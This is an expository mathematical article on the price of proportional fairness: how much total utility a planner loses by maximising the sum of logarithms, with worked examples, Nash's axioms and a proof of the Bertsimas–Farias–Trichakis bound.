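# The price of proportional fairness: how much total utility is lost when allocations maximise the sum of logarithms

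## Total utility, the sum of logarithms, and the price of fairness

The price of fairness measures how much total benefit a group gives up when a planner divides scarce resources by a fair rule instead of maximising the total. The idea comes from operations research, economics and game theory, and it applies to almost anything that several parties want and cannot all have in full, such as airport landing slots, communication network capacity or machine time. Each party's utility is a number that expresses how well that party does. Proportional fairness, a widely used fair rule, chooses the division that maximises the sum of the logarithms of these utilities.

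In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) motivate the measure with the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must decide when each flight takes off and lands and revise the schedule when the weather changes. Delays cost US passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion in direct operating costs in the twelve months to September 2008. Researchers had published many methods for computing schedules that minimise the total cost of delay, but the great majority had not gone into use. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this to concerns about fairness, because the new schedules would have left some airlines better off than under existing practice and others worse off. A regulator might accept a schedule with a somewhat higher total cost if every airline found it acceptable, and would want to know how much higher that cost would be.

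### The planner and the utility set

A planner chooses a feasible allocation x for n players, meaning one that satisfies the capacity limits and all other constraints. The planner knows every player's utility function and fully controls the allocation. Player i receives a nonnegative utility fᵢ(x), so each allocation produces a list of n utilities, u = (u₁, …, uₙ). The utility set U contains every list that a feasible allocation can produce.

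Once U is known, the slots or the bandwidth no longer matter. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example with two resources, A and B, and two players. Each player's utility is the square root of the sum of the fractions of A and B that he receives. The planner has one unit of each resource, so the squares of the two utilities can add up to at most 2, and U is a quarter of a disc with radius √2. Any other problem with the same U has the same fair and efficient points.

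The maximum achievable utility Lᵢ of player i is the most that i could get if the planner ignored all other players' utilities. In the quarter disc, L₁ = L₂ = √2.

Most of the theory assumes that U is compact and convex. A compact set is bounded and includes its own boundary. Without the boundary, the planner might have no best point to choose. For example, if two players could have any utilities with a sum strictly below 1, every allocation could be slightly improved, so no maximum would exist. A convex set has no dents or holes, because it contains every weighted average of its points. If u and v are in U, then so is θu + (1 − θ)v for every θ between 0 and 1.

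In real problems, the set of possible utilities often isn't convex at first, but lotteries can make it so. Suppose a planner has a single ticket and two players who each value it at 1. The possible outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and, if the planner throws the ticket away, (0, 0). A fair coin toss gives each player an expected utility of 1/2, and a biased coin can give any other point on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) uses the same argument to make the set of possible bargains convex, since mixing two available outcomes with the right probabilities gives any point on the line between them. The argument requires the players to judge how they fare by expected utility, even though one of them will have no ticket after the toss.

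The other route does not rely on chance. A utility function is concave if each further unit of a resource adds no more than the unit before it, as with the square root above. If the planner mixes two feasible allocations half and half, each player receives the average of two bundles and, because utilities are concave, is at least as well off as the average of the two original utilities. If any player is better off than that, the planner withholds resources from them until their utility falls exactly to the average. So the averaged point is in U, and the same reasoning works for unequal weights. Bertsimas and colleagues prove this for problems in which the planner can mix any two feasible allocations and leave resources unused. Each player's utility must also depend only on that player's own share, never fall when the share grows, and be concave, continuous and zero for an empty share.

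In some problems the set of achievable utilities is not convex, for instance when goods cannot be divided and the players reject lotteries, or when radio transmitters interfere so strongly that one user's gain disrupts everyone else. Then two allocations can tie for the greatest sum of logarithms and still have different totals, as (1, 4) and (2, 2) do, so the price of fairness may depend on which one the planner picks. The worst-case guarantees for convex sets also do not apply.

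### Two ways to choose, and the loss between them

A planner who cares only about efficiency picks the utilitarian allocation, the point of U with the greatest total utility u₁ + … + uₙ. Welfare economists also call it the Bentham–Edgeworth solution. In a communication network where each client's utility is its transmission rate, the total is the traffic the network carries. The total doesn't depend on how utility is distributed, so (10, 0) and (5, 5) count as equally good.

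The proportionally fair allocation is the point of U that solves

maximise log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ.

The allocation that maximises the sum of the logarithms also maximises the product u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, and the logarithm rises whenever its argument does. The base of the logarithm makes no difference.

The logarithm of a utility tends to minus infinity as the utility approaches zero, so maximising the sum of logarithms never leaves a player with nothing if this can be avoided. It can always be avoided when U is convex and every Lᵢ is above zero. The equal-weight average of the n players' best allocations is then in U and gives player i at least Lᵢ/n. Convexity also makes the proportionally fair point unique. If two different points tied for the greatest sum of logarithms, their midpoint would have a greater sum, because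 the logarithm of the average of two different positive numbers is greater than the average of their logarithms.

Write T for the greatest total utility in U and F for the total under the proportionally fair allocation. The price of fairness is the share of T that the planner gives up:

price of fairness = (T − F) / T = 1 − F/T.

If several points of U tie for the greatest total, they all give the same T, so the price does not depend on which one the planner chooses. The price lies between 0 and 1. In the quarter disc it is 0, because both rules lead to the point (1, 1). Replacing F by the total under some other fair rule gives the price of that rule. Bertsimas and colleagues do this for max-min fairness, which gives priority to the worst-off player.

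The formula adds the players' utilities, which makes sense only if they are in comparable units. A common convention is to rescale every player's utility so that Lᵢ = 1. A utility of 0.6 then means 60% of the best the player could have had.

### A worked example: one hour on a machine

Two players each have a job for the same machine, and the planner has one hour of machine time to divide. Player 1's job takes 45 minutes and player 2's takes the whole hour. Each player's utility is the fraction of the job that gets done, so both utilities lie between 0 and 1. A full unit of u₁ uses three quarters of the hour and a full unit of u₂ uses all of it, so the planner can reach exactly the pairs with

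(3/4)u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ u₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ u₂ ≤ 1.

This set is compact and convex, and L₁ = L₂ = 1, because the planner could finish either player's job by ignoring the other player.

Both rules use all the machine time, so u₂ = 1 − (3/4)u₁ and the total is u₁ + u₂ = 1 + u₁/4. The total rises with u₁ because player 1's job is shorter, so a minute spent on it completes a larger fraction of the job. The utilitarian planner therefore finishes player 1's job (u₁ = 1), which gives the allocation (1, 1/4) and a total of 5/4.

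To find the proportionally fair allocation, the planner maximises the product u₁ × (1 − (3/4)u₁) = u₁ − (3/4)u₁². Its derivative, 1 − (3/2)u₁, is zero at u₁ = 2/3, which gives u₂ = 1/2 and a total utility of 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6. This allocation splits the hour equally.

| Allocation | Minutes for player 1 | Minutes for player 2 | u₁ | u₂ | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 45 | 15 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/4 |
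| Proportionally fair | 30 | 30 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/6 | 1/3 |
| All to player 2 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The price of fairness is (5/4 − 7/6) ÷ (5/4) = (1/12) ÷ (5/4) = 1/15, or about 6.7%. Player 2's utility doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, while player 1's falls by a third. The price measures only the change in the total, so a planner deciding whether the trade-off is worthwhile also has to look at the individual utilities.

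The price depends on how unequal the jobs are. If player 1's job also took the full hour, every division that used the whole hour would have a total of exactly 1, so the price would be zero. The price would also be zero if player 1's job took 30 minutes or less, since an equal split would be enough to finish it and the two rules would agree. Utility is lost when player 1's job takes between 30 minutes and an hour, because player 1 then makes better use of the machine than player 2 but needs more than half of the hour to finish. For two players with equal maximum achievable utilities, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the loss never exceeds about 8.6% for any convex set of utilities.

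### Where the rule and the measure come from

Maximising a product of utilities goes back to Nash, who studied bargaining between two people rather than allocation by a planner. The two can gain by cooperating in more than one way and must agree on which. Each person's utility is zero if they fail to agree, so the utilities measure gains over no deal. Nash set out a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, for example that the two never settle on an outcome when another would be better for both. He proved that the only point of a compact, convex set of utility pairs that meets all the conditions is the one with the greatest product of gains.

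Nash illustrates his solution with a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine small goods between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60 and the total is 17. The greatest possible total is 18, which they would reach if Bill kept the ball, worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. The gains would then be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. If Bill's units can be added to Jack's, the price of fairness is 1/18, or about 5.6%. Nash would not have added them, since the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary in his theory, and maximising the product gives the same bargain whatever the scales.

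The rule entered engineering as proportional fairness. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, studied how users of a large network should adjust their sending rates. In the simplest schemes, a sender raises its rate in small equal steps while the network is clear and cuts it by a fraction when congestion appears. The paper generalised these schemes to large networks and proved that the rates settle at an optimum that meets a proportional fairness criterion. The proof uses a single function of all the rates, which moves steadily towards its best value as the algorithms run. The network as a whole thus has an implicit objective, although no planner computes it.

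Bertsimas and colleagues studied how much total utility is lost under this rule in an article published in *Operations Research* in January 2011. Later authors usually credit the article with the term "price of fairness", but Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues had already used the term in *The Efficiency of Fair Division*, a 2009 conference paper on the efficiency lost to fairness. Bertsimas and colleagues submitted their article that same year. The two papers use different notions of fairness.

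### Similar names for different things

Vardi and Haskell (2024), in *The Price of Fairness of Scheduling a Scarce Resource*, and Caragiannis and colleagues define the price of fairness as a ratio of the two totals instead of a relative loss. With the greatest total on top, the ratio in the machine example is (5/4) ÷ (7/6) = 15/14, or about 1.07. A ratio R corresponds to a relative loss of 1 − 1/R. The two measures are easy to confuse when the loss is small, since a ratio of 1.07 looks like a loss of 7% but is a loss of 6.7%. They differ widely when the loss is large. A ratio of 10 is a loss of 90%, and the loss approaches 100% as the ratio grows without limit.

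In cake-cutting, the branch of mathematics that deals with dividing a varied good among people with different tastes, an allocation is "proportional" if each of the n players receives at least 1/n of the value that the player puts on the whole. In the machine example that means at least 1/2 for each player, so every full use of the hour that gives player 1 between 22.5 and 30 minutes is proportional, but only the 30-minute split is proportionally fair. On a convex utility set the proportionally fair allocation always gives player i at least Lᵢ/n, so it is proportional, but many proportional allocations are not proportionally fair. Caragiannis and colleagues studied the price of proportionality in the cake-cutting sense, along with the prices of envy-freeness (no player prefers another's share) and equitability (all players are equally well off), so their bounds do not apply to maximising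 the sum of logarithms.

Computer scientists who work on clustering use "proportional fairness" for another idea, which does not involve logarithms. They place k centres among a set of points, each of which is better off with a closer centre. A placement is proportionally fair if, for every group containing at least a 1/k share of the points, no new location would be closer to every member than that member's current centre.

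The price of anarchy is also a relative loss of total utility, but it measures the loss caused by selfish behaviour. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) analyses users who offer payments for a share of a congested resource and anticipate how their own offers will change its price. The group still reaches at least 3/4 of the greatest possible total utility, both on a single resource and on a network where users pay separately for each link. The price of fairness measures the loss when a planner who knows all the utilities and could impose the utilitarian allocation chooses a fair one instead. Bertsimas and colleagues exclude selfish behaviour by assumption, so the price of fairness does not include any loss from players misreporting their utilities to the planner.

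## How the sum of logarithms weighs one player's gain against another's

In the machine example, setting one derivative to zero gave the equal split of the hour. A short inequality identifies the allocation that maximises the sum of logarithms for any convex utility set and any number of players. It also shows where the loss in total utility comes from.

### The condition that identifies the fair allocation

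Write p = (p₁, …, pₙ) for the proportionally fair allocation, with every pᵢ above zero. Then every feasible u satisfies

(u₁ − p₁)/p₁ + … + (uₙ − pₙ)/pₙ ≤ 0.

Each term is the proportional change in one player's utility when the planner moves from p to u. In any feasible move away from p, the percentage gains therefore add up to no more than the percentage losses, which is why the rule is called proportional fairness.

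To prove this, suppose some feasible u made the sum positive. Because U is convex, the planner can move a small fraction t of the way from p towards u and stay inside U. The slope of the logarithm at pᵢ is 1/pᵢ, so this step changes the sum of the logarithms by about t times the left-hand side of the condition. That change would be positive, so p would not have the greatest sum of logarithms.

Any feasible point p that meets the condition also maximises the sum of logarithms. The graph of the logarithm never rises above its tangent, so log uᵢ ≤ log pᵢ + (uᵢ − pᵢ)/pᵢ for each player. Adding these inequalities and applying the condition shows that no feasible point has a greater sum of logarithms than p. The condition is thus both necessary and sufficient, as Cao, Ding and Granot point out in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*. Only the proof of necessity needs convexity. For example,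 if (1, 4) and (2, 2) are the only two outcomes, both maximise the product but neither meets the condition, because moving from either one to the other doubles one player's utility and halves the other's, a sum of +50%.

A planner can use the condition to judge proposed transfers. Suppose two players have utilities of 10 and 2, and a reallocation would give the first player one more unit, a gain of 10%. The planner should accept if the second player loses less than 0.2, which is 10% of 2. A utilitarian planner would accept any loss smaller than 1, and a max-min fair planner would accept no loss for the worse-off player.

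In the machine example, moving from the fair allocation (2/3, 1/2) to the utilitarian allocation (1, 1/4) raises player 1's utility by 50% and lowers player 2's by 50%, so the percentage changes sum to zero. The reverse move lowers player 1's utility by 33% and raises player 2's by 100%. This sum is positive, so the utilitarian allocation fails the test. The percentages differ between the two moves because each is measured relative to the player's utility before the move.

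### The fair allocation as a weighted total

Each term of the condition equals uᵢ/pᵢ − 1, so the condition is the same as

u₁/p₁ + u₂/p₂ + … + uₙ/pₙ ≤ n.

The points where the two sides are equal form a line for two players, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. This surface passes through p, where every term equals 1, and all of U lies on one side of it, so it is called a supporting hyperplane. It meets player i's axis at n × pᵢ, so with two players p is the midpoint of the segment between the axes. In the machine example the inequality is (3/2)u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 2, which is the time limit multiplied by two. The line runs from (4/3, 0) to (0, 1), and its midpoint is p = (2/3, 1/2).

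The inequality also means that p maximises a weighted total of utilities, in which player i's weight is 1/pᵢ. A player with half as much utility as another at the fair allocation has twice the weight. The planner cannot use these weights to find p, because they are not known until p is. The utilitarian rule, by contrast, gives every player the same weight. If all the pᵢ are equal, the weighted total is a constant multiple of total utility, so p maximises both and the price of fairness is zero.

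In the machine example, the weights are 3/2 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. A unit of player 2's utility therefore counts 4/3 as much as a unit of player 1's, but it also takes 4/3 as much machine time, so every way of dividing the full hour between them gives the same weighted total.

### A check for a single problem

A planner who has computed the fair allocation can put a ceiling on its price without finding the utilitarian allocation. Let m be the largest of the pᵢ. For any feasible u,

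u₁ + … + uₙ = p₁(u₁/p₁) + … + pₙ(uₙ/pₙ) ≤ m(u₁/p₁ + … + uₙ/pₙ) ≤ m × n.

The greatest total utility T is therefore at most n × m, while the fair total F is n times the mean of the fair utilities. Dividing one by the other gives

price of fairness ≤ 1 − (mean of the fair utilities)/(largest fair utility).

*On the Fairness of Rate Allocation in Gaussian Multiple Access Channel* (Shum and Sung, 2006) uses the bound as a step in a proof, where the utilities are the data rates of users who share a communication channel. If five players have fair utilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean is 0.4 and the price cannot exceed 20%, whatever the rest of the utility set contains.

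In the machine example, the mean fair utility is 7/12 and the largest is 2/3, so the ceiling is 12.5%, while the true price is 6.7%. The ceiling is too high because the argument allows for a total of 4/3, which would require player 1 to reach a utility of 4/3, but player 1's job is finished at 1. Adding the limits uᵢ ≤ Lᵢ to the inequality lowers the greatest total to 5/4, its true value. The ceiling equals the true price when the player with the largest fair utility could get n times as much if the planner ignored everyone else.

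### What each player is sure to get

The same inequality gives a guarantee for each player. Take the feasible point at which player i reaches the maximum achievable utility Lᵢ. The other players' utilities there are zero or more, so the term Lᵢ/pᵢ alone cannot exceed n. Hence

pᵢ ≥ Lᵢ/n.

With ten players, each gets at least a tenth of the most that the planner could have given them.

Adding up these guarantees gives a crude bound on the price of fairness. The fair total is at least (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n. The greatest total, T, is at most L₁ + … + Lₙ, since no player i gets more than Lᵢ. The fair total is therefore at least T/n, so the price of fairness is at most 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two players and 90% for ten.

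No upper bound on the price below 1 − 1/n holds for all convex sets if the players' maximum achievable utilities can be very different. Suppose two players share a resource and each one's utility is proportional to the share received, but the whole resource is worth 100 to player 1 and only 1 to player 2. The proportionally fair allocation splits it equally, giving utilities of 50 and 0.5. The total is 50.5 instead of the possible 100, a price of 49.5%. With n players, the price approaches 1 − 1/n as one player's value for the resource grows relative to the others'. Shum and Sung found that the price can also be made arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/n in a standard model of a transmitter that sends separate messages to several receivers, by choosing the receivers' noise levels.

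When players have equal maximum achievable utilities, the crude bound is far too pessimistic. For two such players, it limits the loss to 50%, while Bertsimas and colleagues proved that the loss is at most 8.6%.

### Changing the units, and Nash's axioms

Suppose the planner measures player 1's utility in different units, so that every value of u₁ is multiplied by a positive number a. The product of the utilities at every feasible allocation is then also multiplied by a, which adds the constant log a to every sum of logarithms. The same allocation therefore still has the greatest product, and the only change at the fair point is that p₁ becomes a × p₁. The change of units can, however, affect which allocation has the greatest total utility, so the utilitarian allocation and the measured price of fairness may both change.

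Adding a constant to a player's utility does change the fair allocation. If player 1 in the machine example started with a utility of 1 before getting any machine time, the planner would maximise (1 + u₁) × (1 − (3/4)u₁). The solution is u₁ = 1/6, which takes only seven and a half minutes of machine time. The rule therefore depends on what counts as zero. Nash's solution measures each player's gain from a fallback, which is the utility they get if the players fail to agree. Proportional fairness is the special case in which every fallback is zero.

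Later authors usually present Nash's conditions for a reasonable agreement as four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** The solution must not waste utility. Nash asked only that no other feasible point be better for both players, on the ground that each wants the best bargain available.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the players leaves the utility set unchanged, they must receive equal utilities. For Nash this expressed equal bargaining skill. For a planner it means having no favourites when the problem itself gives no reason for any.
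- **Scale invariance.** A change in one player's units must rescale that player's utility at the solution and alter nothing else. Nash did not number this as an assumption, because in his theory a person's utility has no fixed unit to begin with.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options disappear but the old solution remains feasible, it must remain the solution. Nash argued that two people who would settle on a bargain with every option open should be willing to rule out some of the other options in advance.

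Nash uses the supporting line to prove that these axioms select the point with the greatest product. He first changes both players' units so that this point becomes (1, 1) and the line becomes u₁ + u₂ = 2, with no feasible point above it. Next he encloses the utility set in a large square that has one side on this line and is symmetric between the players. If the whole square were feasible, symmetry would require equal utilities and Pareto optimality would leave only (1, 1). The actual utility set lies within the square and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom (1, 1) is its solution too. Changing the units back gives the result for the original set.

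The fourth axiom is open to challenge. Suppose player 1 in the machine example had more work of the same kind, enough to fill the hour and reach a utility of 4/3. The proportionally fair allocation would still be (2/3, 1/2), so player 1 loses nothing when the extra work disappears and their best possible outcome drops from 4/3 to 1. In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a solution that replaces this axiom with one about how the solution should respond when the utility set grows. As Cao and colleagues explain, it gives both players the largest possible equal fraction of their maximum achievable utilities. With the extra work, it also picks (2/3, 1/2). Without that work, both players get a utility of 4/7, and player 1's machine time falls from 30 minutes to about 26. The choice between the two solutions depends on whether a player's best possible outcome should affect how much of the resource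 they get.

Without the symmetry axiom, players can have different bargaining weights. The planner multiplies the logarithm of each player's utility by that player's weight before adding, and the percentage changes in the fairness condition are multiplied by the same weights. A player with a weight of 2 counts as much as two identical players with a weight of 1 each.

### When fairness costs nothing

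The price is zero whenever the fair utilities are equal, but it can also be zero when they are unequal. If player 1's job in the machine example took only 20 minutes, the fair utilities would be 1 and 2/3, and the price would be zero. The allocation (1, 2/3) is a corner of the utility set, where many lines touch the set, including the one with equal weights. If the boundary is smooth at p, only one flat surface touches it there, and the price is zero only if the fair utilities are equal.

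There is also a large class of problems in which the price is always zero because the total does not depend on who gets what. Maddah-Ali, Mobasher and Khandani, in *Fairness in Multiuser Systems with Polymatroid Capacity Region*, describe many shared communication channels of this type. A polymatroid is a set of nonnegative utilities in which each group of players S has a cap v(S) on its combined utility, with no other constraints. The caps must meet three requirements:

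- The cap of the empty group is zero.
- Adding players to a group never lowers its cap.
- For any two groups S and T, v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T), where S ∪ T contains everyone in either group and S ∩ T everyone in both.

The last property, submodularity, means that a new player raises the cap of a large group by no more than it raises the cap of a smaller group within it.

In a polymatroid, every Pareto optimal allocation has the same total utility. Chakrabarty, Goel and colleagues prove this in *Submodularity Helps in Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*. If groups S and T have both reached their caps, their combined utilities add up to v(S) + v(T), which is at least v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T). The utilities of S ∪ T and S ∩ T add up to the same amount, and neither can exceed its cap, so both must be at their caps too. At a Pareto optimal allocation, every player belongs to some group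 at its cap, since otherwise the planner could give that player more without taking from anyone else. Joining these groups one by one shows that the group of all players is at its cap, so the total is the greatest possible. The proportionally fair allocation is Pareto optimal, so the price of proportional fairness is zero.

One of the paper's examples has several divisible items, each with a fixed value to every player who can use it and no value to anyone else. Suppose item A is worth 4 to players 1 and 2, and item B is worth 1 to players 2 and 3. The fair allocation splits A equally and gives B to player 3, for utilities of (2, 2, 1). Although the weights differ (1/2, 1/2 and 1), the planner cannot raise the total by favouring players 1 and 2, because every allocation that wastes nothing has a total of 5.

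A radio channel on which several users transmit to one receiver has the same structure. In the standard model, the combined rate of any group is at most ½ log₂(1 + the group's total power divided by the noise power), in bits per use of the channel. If two users transmit with 1 and 14 times the power of the noise, their rates are at most 0.5 for the first, about 1.95 for the second and 2 for both together. The receiver can decode the users one after the other, and the order affects only how the total of 2 is divided. Decoding the stronger user first gives rates of 0.5 and 1.5, and the opposite order gives about 0.05 and 1.95. The first of these allocations is the proportionally fair one, so the weaker user gets as much as it could alone, without reducing the total. Shum and Sung prove that in every polymatroid the proportionally fair and max-min fair allocations coincide.

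The result depends on a one-to-one exchange rate between the players' utilities. Chakrabarty and colleagues also describe a network with two links, each of capacity 1. Player 1 can send traffic over either link, but player 2's only route uses both, so the limit is u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 2. The fair allocation is (1, 1/2), which totals 3/2. The greatest total is 2, reached when player 1 gets everything, so the price of fairness is 25%.

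Submodularity can fail even where all the limits are caps on groups' combined utilities. The paper has an example with three players, in which each player's cap is 3, each pair's is 4 and the cap for all three is 6. The cap for players 1 and 2 and the cap for players 2 and 3 add up to 8, but submodularity would require at least 9. The proportionally fair allocation is still (2, 2, 2), which has the greatest possible total. But if player 1 has a fallback utility of 1.6 and the others have none, the product of gains is greatest at (2.4, 1.6, 1.6). The total is then 5.6 instead of 6, although (2, 2, 2) would still leave everyone above their fallback. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that, for limits of this kind, the total is the greatest possible for every choice of fallbacks and every subset of the players only if the caps are submodular.

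## The Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis bound and its proof

When all players have the same maximum achievable utility, a much stronger guarantee than the crude bound holds. Bertsimas and colleagues proved it for every utility set U that is convex and compact, with n ≥ 2 players whose maximum achievable utilities are equal and greater than zero:

price of proportional fairness ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

The right-hand side equals (1 − 1/√n)², which is easier to compute. With four players, for example, it is (1 − 1/2)² = 25%.

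| Players n | Bound on the price | Crude bound 1 − 1/n | Greatest total ÷ fair total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 50% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 17.9% | 66.7% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 30.6% | 80% | 1.44 |
| 9 | 44.4% | 88.9% | 1.80 |
| 16 | 56.3% | 93.8% | 2.29 |
| 100 | 81% | 99% | 5.26 |

The last column gives the bound as a ratio. The greatest total is at most n/(2√n − 1) times the fair total, a factor slightly larger than √n/2 when n is large. The crude bound gives a factor of n.

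As long as U meets the conditions, the bound depends only on the number of players, not on the kind of resource, the number of constraints or the shape of the utility functions. With up to 11 players, the fair allocation always keeps more than half of the greatest total. The guarantee weakens as the group grows, and with 400 players it allows a loss of 90%.

### A short proof

The shortest proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Cao and colleagues apply to derive the same bound. As before, T is the greatest total utility, F is the total under the fair allocation, and pᵢ is player i's fair utility.

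The proof starts by dividing every utility by the common maximum, so that each player's maximum achievable utility is 1. This divides T and F by the same number, so the price is unchanged.

Next, give each player a weight cᵢ = 1/(n × pᵢ). The fairness condition from the previous section, divided by n, becomes

c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ ≤ 1 for every feasible u.

If the players share one hour on a machine, as in the earlier example, the weight cᵢ is the length of player i's job in hours. In that example, the fair utilities of 2/3 and 1/2 give weights of 3/4 and 1, which are the lengths of the two jobs. The inequality limits every allocation to one hour of machine time. At the fair allocation each player uses exactly 1/n of the hour, because cᵢ × pᵢ = 1/n.

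Each weight is at least 1/n because no fair utility exceeds 1, and at most 1 because every player gets at least 1/n of the maximum achievable utility.

Now let y = (y₁, …, yₙ) be a utilitarian allocation, so that the yᵢ add up to T. Split the fair total into two parts:

F = [y₁p₁ + … + yₙpₙ] + [(1 − y₁)p₁ + … + (1 − yₙ)pₙ].

In the machine example, the first bracket weights each player's fair utility by the fraction of the job that the utilitarian planner completes, and the second weights it by the fraction left undone.

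The second bracket is at least (n − T)/n, because every pᵢ is at least 1/n and the undone fractions add up to n − T.

For the first bracket, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is needed. It holds for any two lists of n numbers: multiply them entry by entry, add up the products and square the result, and the answer is never more than the sum of squares of one list times the sum of squares of the other. With the lists √(cᵢyᵢ) and √(yᵢ/cᵢ), whose entry-by-entry products are the yᵢ, this gives

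T² ≤ (c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ) × (y₁/c₁ + … + yₙ/cₙ).

The first factor on the right is at most 1, because y is feasible. The second factor is n times the first bracket, because 1/cᵢ = n × pᵢ. The first bracket is therefore at least T²/n.

In the machine example, a utilitarian planner who completes T jobs' worth of work in an hour uses on average at most 1/T of an hour per job. If each of those jobs took exactly 1/T of an hour, an equal share of 1/n of an hour would complete the fraction T/n of each. By the inequality, differences in length can only raise the average fraction completed.

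Adding the two parts gives

F ≥ (T² + n − T)/n,

and dividing by T gives

F/T ≥ T/n + 1/T − 1/n.

The right-hand side is smallest at T = √n, because T/n + 1/T exceeds 2/√n by (T − √n)²/(nT), which is zero there and positive for any other T. So F/T is at least 2/√n − 1/n = (2√n − 1)/n, and the price, 1 − F/T, is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

### Why the square root appears

Before the last step, the proof gives a limit that depends on T. It can be written as a product:

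price of fairness ≤ (1 − 1/T) × (1 − T/n).

The total T lies between 1, which the planner can reach by serving a single player, and n, which would mean everyone gets their maximum at once. The first factor is zero at T = 1 and the second is zero at T = n. Their product is greatest at T = √n, where both factors equal 1 − 1/√n.

A planner who knows T can use this formula to bound the price. In the machine example, T = 5/4 and n = 2, so the price is at most 0.2 × 0.375 = 7.5%. This is closer to the true price of 6.7% than the general two-player bound of 8.6%.

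Now suppose that 100 players share the hour. A few have short jobs, which together take exactly one hour, and everyone else has a job that takes the whole hour. The utilitarian planner can finish all the short jobs and leave the others untouched. The fair planner gives each player 36 seconds, which completes 1% of a long job.

| Short jobs | Length of each | Greatest total | Fair total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
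| 1 | 60 min | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 30 min | 2 | 1.02 | 49% |
| 5 | 12 min | 5 | 1.2 | 76% |
| 10 | 6 min | 10 | 1.9 | 81% |
| 20 | 3 min | 20 | 4.8 | 76% |
| 50 | 72 s | 50 | 25.5 | 49% |
| 100 | 36 s | 100 | 100 | 0% |

With only two short jobs, the utilitarian planner gains little by favouring them. With 50, each is so short that 36 seconds completes half of it, so the fair planner also gets a good part of the gain. The loss is greatest with ten short jobs, the square root of 100. Those ten contribute 1 to the fair total and the 90 long jobs contribute 0.9.

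The same pattern with √n short jobs gives a fair total of 2 − 1/√n, which is below 2 for any number of players. The greatest total is √n, so the ratio of the greatest total to the fair total is close to √n/2. The loss is at least 76% for any number of short jobs from 5 to 20, so a large loss does not require one exact configuration.

### The original proof, through the knapsack problem

The 2011 proof starts from the same weights. Bertsimas and colleagues bound T from above, without using the utilitarian allocation itself, by keeping only two of the planner's constraints and finding the largest total utility those two allow. The constraints are that no utility exceeds 1 and that the weighted sum c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ is at most 1.

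This is a form of the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable items to carry under a weight limit. Here every item has value 1, and items can be divided. Packing the lightest items first, which on the machine means doing the shortest jobs first, maximises the total value. If ℓ whole items fit, along with a fraction δ of the next, the total value is ℓ + δ, so T is at most ℓ + δ.

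Cao and colleagues describe the same step as replacing U by a larger set that has only these two limits. The fair allocation is the same in both sets, because p still meets the fairness condition. The maximum total in the larger set is at least as great, so the price is at least as high. The larger set is the utility set of n jobs with lengths cᵢ on one machine. Every convex problem with equal maximum achievable utilities therefore has a corresponding machine problem with the same number of players and a price at least as high, so the search for the worst case can be limited to lists of job lengths between 1/n and 1.

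Bertsimas and colleagues then look for the weights that make the ratio of the fair total to ℓ + δ as small as possible. This is awkward to do directly, because ℓ jumps as the weights change. They reduce the n weights to two numbers. One is the packed total, K = ℓ + δ. The other is h, the harmonic mean of the packed items' weights, with the cut item counted in proportion to the part packed. (The harmonic mean of several numbers is one divided by the average of their reciprocals.) Among all weights that exactly fill the knapsack, equal ones have the smallest sum of reciprocals, so h is at most 1/K. For whatever stays out of the knapsack, the proof uses only the fact that no weight exceeds 1. The ratio is then at least

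K/n + 1/K − 1/n,

which is the same expression as in the short proof, with K in place of T. Its minimum is again at √n.

The two proofs differ mainly in how they handle the favoured players. The 2011 proof solves a separate optimisation problem, which the other proof replaces with one line using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The other proof also uses the utilitarian allocation directly, so it doesn't need the packing.

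A planner who has computed the fair allocation can still use the packing to bound the price for a particular problem. The five players in the previous section had fair utilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If each could get at most 1, their weights would be 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first two items fit whole and take up 0.8 of the capacity, leaving room for 40% of the third. The greatest total is therefore at most 2.4, against a fair total of 2, so the price is at most 16.7%. The simpler check based on the mean and the largest fair utility gave a ceiling of 20%, and the general bound for five players is 30.6%.

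Cao and colleagues also use the knapsack to show where the 2011 bound is loose. In the worst case, the packed items all weigh 1/√n and the items left out all weigh 1. If √n is not a whole number, one item has to be cut, and the bound in effect uses a weight of 1/√n for the packed part and 1 for the rest. An item can have only one weight, so the exact bound is slightly lower. If √n is a whole number, no item needs cutting, and Bertsimas and colleagues describe a communication network that reaches their bound.

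### Where the proof uses each assumption

The proof needs convexity only for the fairness condition, the inequality that limits every feasible allocation to one hour of machine time. In *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015) prove that the crude bound still holds for a utility set of any shape, provided it contains a point that meets this condition.

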